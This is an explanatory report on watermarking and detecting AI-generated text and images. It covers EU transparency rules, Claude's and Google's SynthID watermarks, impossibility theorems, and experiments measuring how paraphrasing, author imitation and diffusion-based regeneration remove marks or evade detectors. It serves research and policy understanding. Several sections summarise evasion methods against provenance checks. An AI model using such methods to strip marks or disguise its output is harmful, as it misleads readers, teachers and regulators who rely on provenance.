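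Better models could also weaken the watermark if they put more probability on a single next word, since this would leave fewer choices in which to hide a pattern. Li and colleagues' results are tentative evidence of this. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected SynthID-Text in every unaltered book summary by OPT-1.3B but in only 44.8% of those by Qwen3-1.7B. On web text, however, the figures were 100% and 98.0%, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation.

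The direction is therefore plausible, but these studies don't give a rate or a basis for a forecast. Whether any watermark could withstand a sufficiently capable attacker is partly a mathematical question, which an impossibility theorem addresses under certain assumptions.

### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other systems, "as far as this is technically feasible".

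Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, to help companies comply. According to the Commission's web page of the same name, signing is voluntary, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the Code generally requires both an imperceptible watermark and a provenance record, a digitally signed note of origin attached to the file. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, can't carry such a note. The Code therefore requires only a watermark for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and acknowledges that the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long texts.

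A company may also restrict access to its detector for free-form text, on the grounds that the results can mislead. It must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools. The restriction is supposed to end when more reliable methods become standard.

The Code lists paraphrasing and repeated translation as typical processing operations, along with cropping an image or changing a file format, and marks should withstand all of these where feasible. It sets no minimum detection rate for paraphrased text, and companies can test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The results above suggest that few word-level watermarks would meet a demanding standard, so what the Code requires for paraphrased text depends heavily on how "where feasible" is interpreted.

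The Code also allows companies to log outputs so they can later check whether a text came from their system. Logging doesn't depend on a pattern surviving in the words, but it raises privacy problems, and the Code doesn't accept it as a substitute for marking.

### Claude's watermark and its competitors

Anthropic has included a text watermark in new Claude models since August 2026 and has been adding it to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists supported models from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3, though the watermark's reliability varies among the older ones. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The detector is in private preview for the groups named in the Code and for some businesses that have to check their own output.

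Anthropic writes that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", but that a rewrite that replaces every word will. It adds that whether the text still counts as AI-generated is then debatable. This is fair when a person rethinks every sentence, but less so when a second model changes the wording in a few seconds. The help page lists paraphrasing, heavy editing and translation as reasons why a text written by Claude might show no mark. Neither page gives a detection rate for any of them, so outsiders can't compare Claude's version with the published tests of SynthID-Text.

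Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, even unaltered ones. The scheme from te Lintelo and colleagues detected only about half of marked texts at 100 tokens. Anthropic also warns that the mark is sparser in factual passages, where fewer words would be correct, and in code, which often has to be exact.

The European Commission (2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among the 103 signatories of the section for providers. Google has the longer record with text, since it developed SynthID-Text and tried it on live Gemini traffic. OpenAI committed to watermarking free-form text when it signed, but its signature doesn't show which method it uses or how well that method survives paraphrasing.

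### When nobody tries to remove the mark

Much AI-written text reaches readers unaltered. People paste an answer into a report or publish a machine translation without wanting to hide where it came from. A watermark can identify such text fairly reliably if the text is long enough, even if a determined attacker could remove the mark.

A watermark's value for enforcement depends on how many people paraphrase. Suppose the university's 100 machine essays all come from a watermarked model, and the detector catches 95% of unaltered essays and 35% of paraphrased ones, close to the figures for OLMoE. If 10 students paraphrase, the detector catches 89 essays. If half do, it catches 65, and if all do, 35. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 10 of the 1,000 human essays in each case, so the share of accusations that are false rises from 10% to 13% and then 22% as more students paraphrase.

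The university could reduce false accusations by requiring a higher score. This is an advantage of watermarks over software that looks for typical AI phrasing. A person who writes like a chatbot may set off that software but has no reason to favour the green words, because the lists are secret and change from word to word. The detector tested by te Lintelo and colleagues flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts after paraphrasing. It flagged up to 5.5% when an unmarked model always chose its most likely next word, because their scheme uses one fixed green list and the researchers had set the threshold on a different kind of text.

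A correct detection can still lead to a wrong accusation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (August 2026) raised the concern that press officers' own drafts could carry an AI signature if they use Claude to clean up, translate or format them. Anthropic's explanation suggests that this is a real risk for translations, where Claude chooses every word, but less so for proofreading, where Claude may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. The watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. That could be relevant evidence for a teacher who forbids all use of AI, but a teacher who allows help with grammar would need to know more about how the student used it.

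A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one, because the text may be too short, someone may have reworded it, or it may come from a model that uses a different mark or none. Paraphrasing with another company's watermarked model should replace the original mark with that company's. As more models add watermarks, text becomes less likely to lose every mark by accident. But each company has its own key, so a fact-checker may have to consult several detectors. The Code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to make these detectors work together.

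## Two proofs that detection must fail, and the experiments that tested them

Even if paraphrasers defeat today's text watermarks, someone could still design a better one. In 2023, two groups of researchers studied mathematically how good any detector could be. One proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without making the text worse. The other proved an upper limit on how well any detector can recognise unwatermarked AI text, and argued that this limit will fall as models improve. Researchers who replied accepted the mathematics but disputed how far it applies to real text.

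### Strong and weak watermarks

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or editing a limited number of words. A strong watermark survives anything an attacker with limited computing power can do, unless the attacker makes the text noticeably worse. The theorem rules out only strong watermarks. A weak one can still help developers keep AI text out of their training data or make cheating less convenient, but in the researchers' words it "will not foil a determined attacker".

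This attacker has an easier task than a paraphraser because the new answer has to match only the original's quality, not its meaning. A student who hands in a machine-written essay may not care if its argument changes, as long as it would get the same grade. Sentence-level schemes such as AliMark hide the pattern in the meaning, so they offer no special protection against an attacker who is free to change the meaning.

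The theorem assumes that the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether one text is at least as good an answer to the prompt as another
- make small changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, where enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other fairly quickly

If both assumptions hold, the attacker can almost always turn a marked text into an unmarked one that is at least as good. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which scheme the company uses.

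The proof relies on the detector's low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags human writing must classify most good answers as unmarked. After enough changes, the attacker's text is no more connected to the key than text by someone who has never used the model, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would miss about 99% of such texts.

The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. But then the company can't add a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues argue that a watermark can work only where there are many good answers, which is also where the attacker can change one good answer into another.

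They expect improvements in models to help attackers more than defenders, mainly because better models should be better judges. They rely on the rule of thumb that checking work is easier than producing it, so a model that can write a good essay should be able to recognise one. Models that also handle images and sound should be able to judge those too. Stronger models can also follow more demanding requests, and each extra requirement leaves fewer good answers in which to hide a pattern.

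Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on three watermarking schemes, using text from Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. The average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant, Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for EXP. All three averages ended below 1.645, a threshold that unmarked text exceeds about 5% of the time. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals, scoring +1 for a strong preference for the altered text and −1 for a strong preference for the original. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, so it preferred the originals only slightly.

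These results are a little weaker than they look. The quality scores cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, and they ignore mild preferences. The green-list average of 1.6 is only just below the threshold, whereas unmarked text should average about zero. Some of the pattern evidently remained, so the attack changed the text less than the proof assumes it can.

### How the assumptions held up

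In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the two assumptions separately and then ran the whole attack. They used text from Llama-3.1-70B and three watermarks: the green list, the meaning-based SIR, and Adaptive, which marks text only where the model has a fairly open choice of words.

To test whether a series of small changes soon turns any good answer into any other, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result had come from. If it did, the model would have to guess. But Llama-3.1-70B identified the source in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified it in the remaining 53.

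The researchers suggest that good answers may form separate islands. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story, but it is hard to imagine turning one into the other through small changes without producing a muddled story along the way.

A text can still be traceable to its source after losing its watermark, though, because a story can keep its plot when the pattern in its words is gone. In the same study, one kind of change removed the SIR watermark from 75% of texts, yet texts changed that way remained traceable. The test shows that the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these attacks, not that the watermarks were safe.

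To test the assumption about judging quality, the researchers collected 795 human comparisons between altered texts and their originals, then compared various models' judgments with them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and has a maximum of 100%. That judge was too expensive to use at every step of an attack, so the researchers used a cheaper one that scored 69.8%. Wrong approvals add up over hundreds of changes, and the text gradually gets worse.

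In the full attack, seven kinds of change removed the three watermarks from 26.1% of texts on average. People reviewed a sample of the successes and judged 60% of them worse than the originals. The success rate was 10.5% when counting only removals that preserved quality.

That average understates the threat because it includes methods that hardly ever worked, which a sensible attacker would drop. With the most effective kind of change for each watermark, the success rate after human review was 18% for Adaptive, 23% for the green list and 49% for SIR. These estimates are rough, since ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination.

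The study also supports keeping detectors private, which the European Code of Practice allows for free-form text. If the attacker could have picked the moment when the watermark score was lowest, which requires access to the detector, the average success rate before human review would have been 36% instead of 26%.

Stronger models would probably weaken the finding about judges first. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that cheap reasoning models might become accurate enough to sustain an attack, and their best judge comes from a generation of models now more than two years old. The effect on traceability is less clear. Large changes move a text further from its source but usually damage it more, though a more skilled model might avoid the damage. Speed was also a barrier. One method took 213 seconds per change, or about six hours for 100 changes, but faster hardware and more efficient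 models would reduce that. The 10% figure therefore describes the models of early 2025, and repeating the experiment with current models could well give a higher figure.

Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack may not be the most efficient one against any particular scheme. It matters because it applies even to schemes nobody has invented yet. A company choosing among existing watermarks should worry more about ordinary paraphrasing, which already defeats many of them.

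### Attackers who have an unmarked model

Both studies assume that the attacker's own model is much weaker than the watermarked one. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that an attacker with an equally good unwatermarked model could ignore the watermarked text and write a new answer. The implication for policy, as Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, is that watermarking can prevent misuse only if every major model has it.

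A watermark therefore restrains a determined attacker only on tasks that require a watermarked model. Unmarked models have been able to write a passable student essay for years. For harder tasks, the protection lasts only the few months it takes open models to catch up, because whoever runs an open model decides whether it adds a watermark.

This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's ability to remove a watermark, so making watermarks more robust would not refute it. Once the attacker has switched models, a detector can analyze only the writing itself.

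### A ceiling for detectors of unmarked text

Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on how well any detector can tell AI text from human text. They measure performance by AUROC, the same metric as the AUC in the watermark tests. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. For any set of texts, people and the model each have some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

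The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest possible detection rate against every false positive rate and measuring the area under the line gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, which is still not good enough for accusing anyone of cheating.

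| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

A university can catch 90% of machine-written essays while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine essays is at least 0.89. The two distributions would have to overlap very little.

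The bound holds for any two sources of text, so it doesn't by itself imply that detection will get harder. Sadasivan and colleagues reach that conclusion by assuming that more advanced models write text closer to human text, which reduces TV. They call this assumption intuitive but admit that it is very difficult to check, because there are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each.

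They offer two pieces of evidence. In the first, small neural networks learned to imitate artificial three-token sequences, and larger networks came closer to the original. In the second, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared the order of the groups in GPT-2's output with their order in web text. The distance between the two shrank as the model grew through four sizes. But sorting words into groups can hide differences between texts, so a small distance doesn't prove that the texts themselves are close. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and had learned only to continue web text, whereas chatbots get further training that changes how they write.

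### More text gives more evidence

The ceiling for a TV of 0.1 applies to a detector that sees one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector may have many texts from the same source, such as all the posts from one social media account. Small differences add up across texts, so the TV between a collection of human texts and a collection of AI texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed grows as 1/TV², so halving the TV between single texts quadruples the number needed.

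Suppose a certain phrase appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, and the posts are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.1, and a detector that judges a single post by this phrase will be right 55% of the time. In 100 posts from one account, about 55 would contain the phrase if an AI wrote them and about 45 if a person did. With a cut-off at 50, the detector would be wrong about 16% of the time. With 400 posts and a cut-off at 200, it would be wrong about 2% of the time.

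Longer texts help for the same reason, although sentences in one essay are less independent than posts written on different days. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited three commercial detectors and found that they worked reasonably well on medium and long texts but were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to a summary by Chicago Booth.

The reply is strongest for a platform looking for automated accounts and weakest for a teacher with one short essay. It assumes that all the texts have the same kind of author. If a person writes half of an account's posts and a model writes the rest, the evidence is weaker.

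### What detectors achieve now

If human and AI writing had already become very similar, no detector could do well on a single text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained on human and AI texts, caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but a competitor's model did almost as well. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that was only asked to judge each text, also caught 97% and flagged one human text.

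The bound implies that TV for these collections must be about 0.97 or higher. Accuracy fell by no more than 3.4% on 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training, which suggests that memorised benchmark texts did not inflate the result much. If the university's detector performed this well, it would flag 97 of the 100 machine-written essays and probably none of the 1,000 written by humans.

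Progress in AI has also improved the detectors. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. Across 61 models, accuracy at judging both the prose and the ideas had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability. Every model judged the same texts, so these results measure how quickly detectors improve but not whether newer models' writing is harder to detect.

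Other recent tests on ordinary English prose mostly agree. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, reports that Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, both classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts correctly. With only 200 of each, the true error rates could still be above 1%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when there should have been almost no machine-written text.

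Detectors do worse on less ordinary material. In the same study of web pages, Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of machine-written texts in languages other than English. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 32.4% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. Detectors can also disagree about published articles of unconfirmed origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified 108 of 500 news articles as human after an earlier version of Pangram had classified them as AI.

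One detector's failure doesn't show that the texts are too alike to tell apart, because TV limits how well the best possible detector can do. The purpose-built detector in *SnapJudge* caught about 92% of the proofs at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the proofs contained plenty of evidence that Pangram had missed.

Experienced readers can also detect AI text well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether 300 English articles were written by a human or by AI. Some were by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one article. They had no special training, yet they beat most of the automatic detectors, even on text that had been paraphrased or altered to sound human. They relied heavily on characteristic words but also noticed subtler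 features. Newer models may have dropped some of those words, so the result may not hold in 2026. Few institutions can afford five expert readers per essay, which also limits the method's use.

### New models and old detectors

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested an existing detector, Pangram, on it in *Hitting a Moving Target*. They had the model rewrite scientific abstracts in its own words. Pangram, which had been nearly perfect on older models, classified only 34% of the rewrites as written or assisted by AI. Pangram's maker reported 99.5% for the same model around the same time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that the shorter texts or unusual prompt in their test may explain the difference.

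Pangram's detection rate was more likely low at first because GPT-5.4's style was unfamiliar than because its writing had become almost indistinguishable from human writing, as Sadasivan and colleagues predicted would happen. The rate rose sharply after an update in May, which no update could have achieved if the two kinds of writing were almost indistinguishable. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with detectors they trained themselves. One trained on a Llama model's output caught only 55% of the text from an open OpenAI model, while detectors trained on output from the model being tested worked well even on single sentences.

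A fixed detector gets worse as new models appear, though not necessarily because those models write more like people. The developer has to keep retraining it, and each update may come weeks or months after a new model is released. This delay resembles the patch gap in software security, except that users have no easy way to know it exists.

### Why models still sound like models

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in huge amounts of mostly human text, so it is puzzling that their writing is so easy to recognise. Much of the explanation seems to be the training that follows. Developers train the resulting "base model" to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which also gives it a characteristic style.

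In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared the two stages. They gave both versions of Llama-3-8B the first sentence of a human-written text and ran the continuations through GPTZero and Pangram.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero's probability that the text is human | Pangram's probability that the text is human |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
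| Instruction-trained | 30.3% | 17.1% |

They found similar gaps for another family of models. The commercial detectors appear to detect the effects of instruction training more than anything common to all machine writing. This fits Sadasivan and colleagues' evidence from GPT-2, which was a base model. Training a model only to imitate human text may well bring its writing closer to that text as the model grows, but the chatbots people use have moved away again. Detectors might also do better on base-model text if their makers trained them on it, so the high scores don't prove that this text is indistinguishable from human writing.

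Style also differs between companies. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, without being given a list of candidates. According to the models' explanations, GPT models hedge and often use aphorisms, Claude models write with dry wit and understated endings, and Gemini models use many adjectives and clichés. If all these companies' models were converging on ordinary human prose, they should be getting harder to tell apart.

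Another sign of AI use is repetition across texts, because a chatbot gives all its users roughly the same style, while people's own styles vary more. Ren and colleagues describe two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. The phrase "sincerely apologize" would not be suspicious in a single email, but it appeared in an unusually large share of the replies, which suggested that many students had used AI to write the apology.

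### Text that imitates a person

Detectors are much less reliable when someone has tried to make AI text sound human. In July 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, AI text from simple prompts, and AI text imitating a specific author. The Decoder reports that all three detectors caught nearly all the text from simple prompts but missed the imitations far more often, especially in scientific writing. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Pangram caught only 3% of texts from models trained to write like a particular author.

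Imitating one author is a harder test for a detector than imitating people in general. The bound applies to any two sources, including a student and a model imitating that student, and the distance between them may be much smaller than that between chatbots and the public.

Ren and colleagues also rewrote AI abstracts to evade detection, and Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. They then gave their own detector a large batch of unlabelled texts, some human and some rewritten, to learn from before it classified each one. It detected 93.3% of the rewritten texts because they still resembled one another. This supports Chakraborty and colleagues' argument that more texts can restore detection, but the same process had produced all the rewritten texts. The method would have less information to use if attackers used many different processes, or if a teacher had only a handful of essays.

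Rewording a text may not hide where its ideas came from. Desai and colleagues tested models on stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of the stories, while other leading models did so in 30% to 80%. The skill is new and varies between models, but it lets detectors examine the ideas in a text, which a paraphraser normally leaves unchanged.

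### Whether the difference will last

Detectors perform much worse against determined evasion, but these studies don't show that ordinary AI writing is becoming undetectable. The results are also too scattered to show how quickly detectors weaken as the attacker's model improves. The work on base models suggests that companies' training choices affect detectability as much as their models' skill does. A company that wanted its chatbot to write like an ordinary person might quite suddenly reduce the difference between the chatbot's writing and human writing, without any advance in general ability.

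The distance could also shrink if people who read a lot of AI text start to write like it. Developers of detectors can no longer assume that new text from the internet is human. Text from before 2022 is safer but increasingly out of date. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones, all written before chatbots were widely used. The share of human sentences that it correctly recognised fell from 85.9% for 2010 to 73.4% for 2020. A widely used method for estimating how much of a body of text comes from AI wrongly attributed 15.1% of the 2020 sentences to machines. Paying people to write new samples under supervision would help, but it is expensive, and people may write differently when they know they are being watched.

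## Image watermarks and denoising

An invisible image watermark is a pattern of small colour changes that software can detect but people can't see. Images have far more room for such a pattern than text does. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, and a watermark can shift each one slightly, whereas a text watermark has to change whole words. But modern image models work by denoising, or reconstructing a plausible clean image from a corrupted one, and a faint pattern can easily disappear in the process.

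### How software embeds and reads the mark

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images, which uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical copy that contains the mark. The decoder estimates whether an image contains the mark. The training process alters images on their way from the encoder to the decoder, for example by cropping, compressing or recolouring them. It rewards correct answers from the decoder as long as the encoder keeps the visible change below a limit.

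The mark can also carry a message, such as which company's generator made the image. A longer message or a more robust mark generally requires a more visible change. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images leave little room to hide a mark, just as text leaves little room for a watermark where only one next word is possible.

Many other schemes hide a fixed string of bits and count how many the detector reads correctly. With 32 bits, an unmarked image matches about 16 by chance. If the detector requires 23 matches, its false positive rate is about 1%, assuming the bits behave like coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits usually don't, so SynthID's developers set its threshold using images known to be marked or unmarked.

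They mainly use human raters to test whether a watermark is invisible, because automatic measures miss obvious flaws. For SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, they collected 5,000 ratings of marked images and 5,000 of unmarked ones. The raters looked for visible flaws without knowing which images were marked. SynthID-O added fewer flaws than any of the seven other watermarking models in the test.

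### Why a denoiser discards the mark

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images, from a light speckle to enough to hide the picture completely, and have the model predict the clean version. The model can't recover exactly what the noise has hidden, so it learns what images usually look like. To create a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. Many AI image editors use the same process but start from the user's picture with some noise added.

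A denoiser learns to remove anything that looks like noise, and *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an invisible watermark resembles noise by design. If a mark is too faint for people to notice, a reconstructed image looks just as plausible without it. The model can therefore remove the mark even if nobody has trained it to remove watermarks.

### The removability theorem

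Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, turned this conflict into a theorem. It assumes that:

- the mark moves the image by at most a distance Δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values
- the attacker adds random noise of typical size σ, either to the image or to a model's internal representation of it
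- converting the image into that representation multiplies the size of the mark by at most L

The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking scheme. Under these assumptions, no detector can exceed this detection rate:

detection rate ≤ Φ(LΔ/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate))

Φ(x) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At a false positive rate of 1%, the subtracted term is about 2.33.

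| Size of the mark relative to the noise (LΔ/σ) | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 95% |

The proof compares a marked image with the same image without the mark. When the added noise is large compared with the difference between the two, the noisy version could easily have come from either. No later processing can restore a distinction that the noise has destroyed, so the limit also applies to future detectors.

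The noise removes the mark, so this limit does not depend on the denoiser's skill. That skill determines how good the image looks afterwards. A second theorem, on image quality, shows that a denoiser able to restore a noisy copy of the unmarked image will almost always do about as well with the marked one.

The third assumption is the hardest to check, because nobody knows a useful general value of L for neural networks. Zhao and colleagues suspect L could be much larger than 1. If so, a carefully designed mark might resist attacks that use such a network. But in the watermarks they measured, the networks made the mark smaller. The theorem is also narrower than the general impossibility theorem for watermarks, because it gives a useful limit only for marks that change the image slightly.

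### Detection before and after

Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images, with detectors set to a false positive rate of 1%. The detectors recognised every watermarked image before the attack. For each of three watermarks, they missed more than 99% of the images afterwards.

The researchers could remove the fourth mark, StegaStamp, only by adding a lot of noise, which also lowered the quality of the image. StegaStamp changed a typical colour value in the photographs by nearly 10 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 2 or 3 for the other marks, and caused noticeable blurring. This fits the theorem, since a larger mark takes more noise to hide.

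The attack succeeded on 98% of images marked with RivaGAN, one of the weaker watermarks, while keeping the typical error below about 8 levels. The quality scores can be misleading because they don't penalise blurring much, and some of the highest-scoring images looked blurred.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that the winner of a 2024 competition to remove invisible watermarks also used a generative model to reconstruct the images, and that their visual quality stayed high.

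### What ideal regeneration leaves out

Fu, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Editing*, state a stronger result for "ideal" regeneration. They measure mutual information, which is how much the new image reveals about the hidden message, and conclude that it falls to zero, so a detector could only guess. But ideal regeneration assumes that the noise has erased everything in the marked image and that nothing else given to the model carries the message. That noise would also erase the original picture, so the model would have to invent a new one.

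Real editors add less noise because their users want to keep the picture, so some of the mark may remain. *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case and finds that stronger edits weaken the mark relative to the noise until it can no longer be recovered reliably. Gu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

Both 2026 papers describe the figures in their tables as hypothetical, so they offer a theoretical argument about the direction of the effect but no measured rate. They also share some authors with each other and with the 2025 paper, so they provide little independent confirmation.

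### Losing a mark by accident

The argument applies equally when nobody wants to remove the mark. Qi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI editor to brighten a picture or remove a blemish. If the editor adds noise to the whole image and redraws it, the mark may disappear. An editor that redraws only a small area may leave enough of the mark to detect.

Gowal and colleagues measured how often conventional editing accidentally removes a watermark. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes, such as rotation, compression and photo filters. The table shows detection rates, with detectors set to an average false positive rate of 0.1% on the most severely edited images.

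| Editing | SynthID-O | Seven other watermarking models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95–100% |
| All changes, random strength | 99.98% | 66–91% |
| Spatial changes such as rotation, random strength | 99.98% | 25–84% |
| All changes, most severe | 99.72% | 54–83% |
| Combined changes, most severe | 98.06% | 4–56% |

SynthID's developers chose the changes themselves, which may have favoured their own system, but the results still show that ordinary editing can erase many published watermarks and that training can largely prevent this. The results don't show how well SynthID survives redrawing by a diffusion model. Gowal and colleagues say they made it robust to "weak" regeneration but give no detection rate for diffusion. They also write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

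### Marks in the starting noise

Tree-Ring puts a watermark into the random noise from which a diffusion model generates an image, rather than adding a faint layer to the finished image. The watermark is a pattern of rings, and it influences the whole picture, including its composition. The detector runs the generation process in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the rings.

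Tree-Ring survives denoising better because its mark is in the starting noise, which affects what the picture shows. A model that keeps the picture's main shapes also tends to keep traces of that noise. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the marked image differs greatly from the one the generator would otherwise have made. Zhao and colleagues show two visibly different pictures of an astronaut riding a horse, made from the same prompt with and without the mark. When they tested Tree-Ring against several attacks, including one with a diffusion model, the detection rate stayed above 99%.

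The difference matters little to someone who asks for a picture of an astronaut and never sees the unmarked version. But Tree-Ring can't protect an existing photograph, because the mark has to be there when generation starts.

Gaussian Shading also puts its mark in the starting noise, but it uses noise that is statistically the same as ordinary random noise. In theory, this does not reduce image quality. But Gowal and colleagues warn that marks embedded during generation can make a model's images less varied, which is very hard to test for. Reversing the generation process is also slow, and they expect detectors to run far more often than generators, since websites may want to check most of the images people share. Each generator may also need its own detector. Google therefore added SynthID after generation, so one system could mark images from all its models.

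Structural marks can also be vulnerable to simple edits, even when they survive most diffusion-based attacks. *Disentangle and Drop* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tree-Ring against three diffusion-based attacks, which removed it from 1%, 15% and 22% of images. Rotation removed it from 72% and cropping from all of them, although Tree-Ring was designed to withstand both.

A newer attack seems to have overcome much of the resistance to diffusion as well. *DRIFT* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% against nine watermarks of three types, including marks built into the generation process.

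### Redrawing is not restoring

In September 2026, Li and colleagues argued that diffusion is a poor tool for removing a watermark when the result must stay close to the original. A diffusion model redraws the image. Strong redrawing overwrites the mark but also changes unrelated details.

They compared several attacks on six watermarks that each carry a string of bits. In the table, guessing would misread 50% of the bits.

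| Attack | Bits misread | Typical error in a colour value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion attack from Zhao and colleagues | 41% | about 16 |
| A reconstruction method without diffusion | 40% | about 9 |
| Li and colleagues' own method | 40% | about 9 |

The three attacks damaged the marks about equally, but diffusion changed the picture considerably more. Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and average colour error is a crude measure of what people notice. *BrushOff* (2026) supports their finding with a measure designed to reflect perceived similarity. By that measure, in tests on 500 paintings, diffusion changed the images about twice as much as another method did at the same removal rate.

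A better diffusion model would probably reduce this damage, but it can't recover information that is no longer in the image. If the noise hides the number plate of a distant car, a weak model may draw a grey smudge, while a strong one draws a sharp, convincing plate with the wrong number.

How much this protects a watermark depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who steals a painting to sell copies, or alters a photograph that others can compare with the original, needs to keep the details. Someone who spreads a fake picture of a flood only needs it to look real, so the model can change the details freely. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for copyright but much weaker for disinformation.

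Removing the watermark also doesn't necessarily hide that an image is AI-generated. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), Google's Gemini still recognised all the images it had generated after the researchers neutralised SynthID, apparently from flaws in the images. The researchers suspect that their removal process made those flaws more obvious, so a cleaner process might leave less evidence.

### SynthID in use

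Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023 and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. A year later, Google put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). That figure includes content from partner companies.

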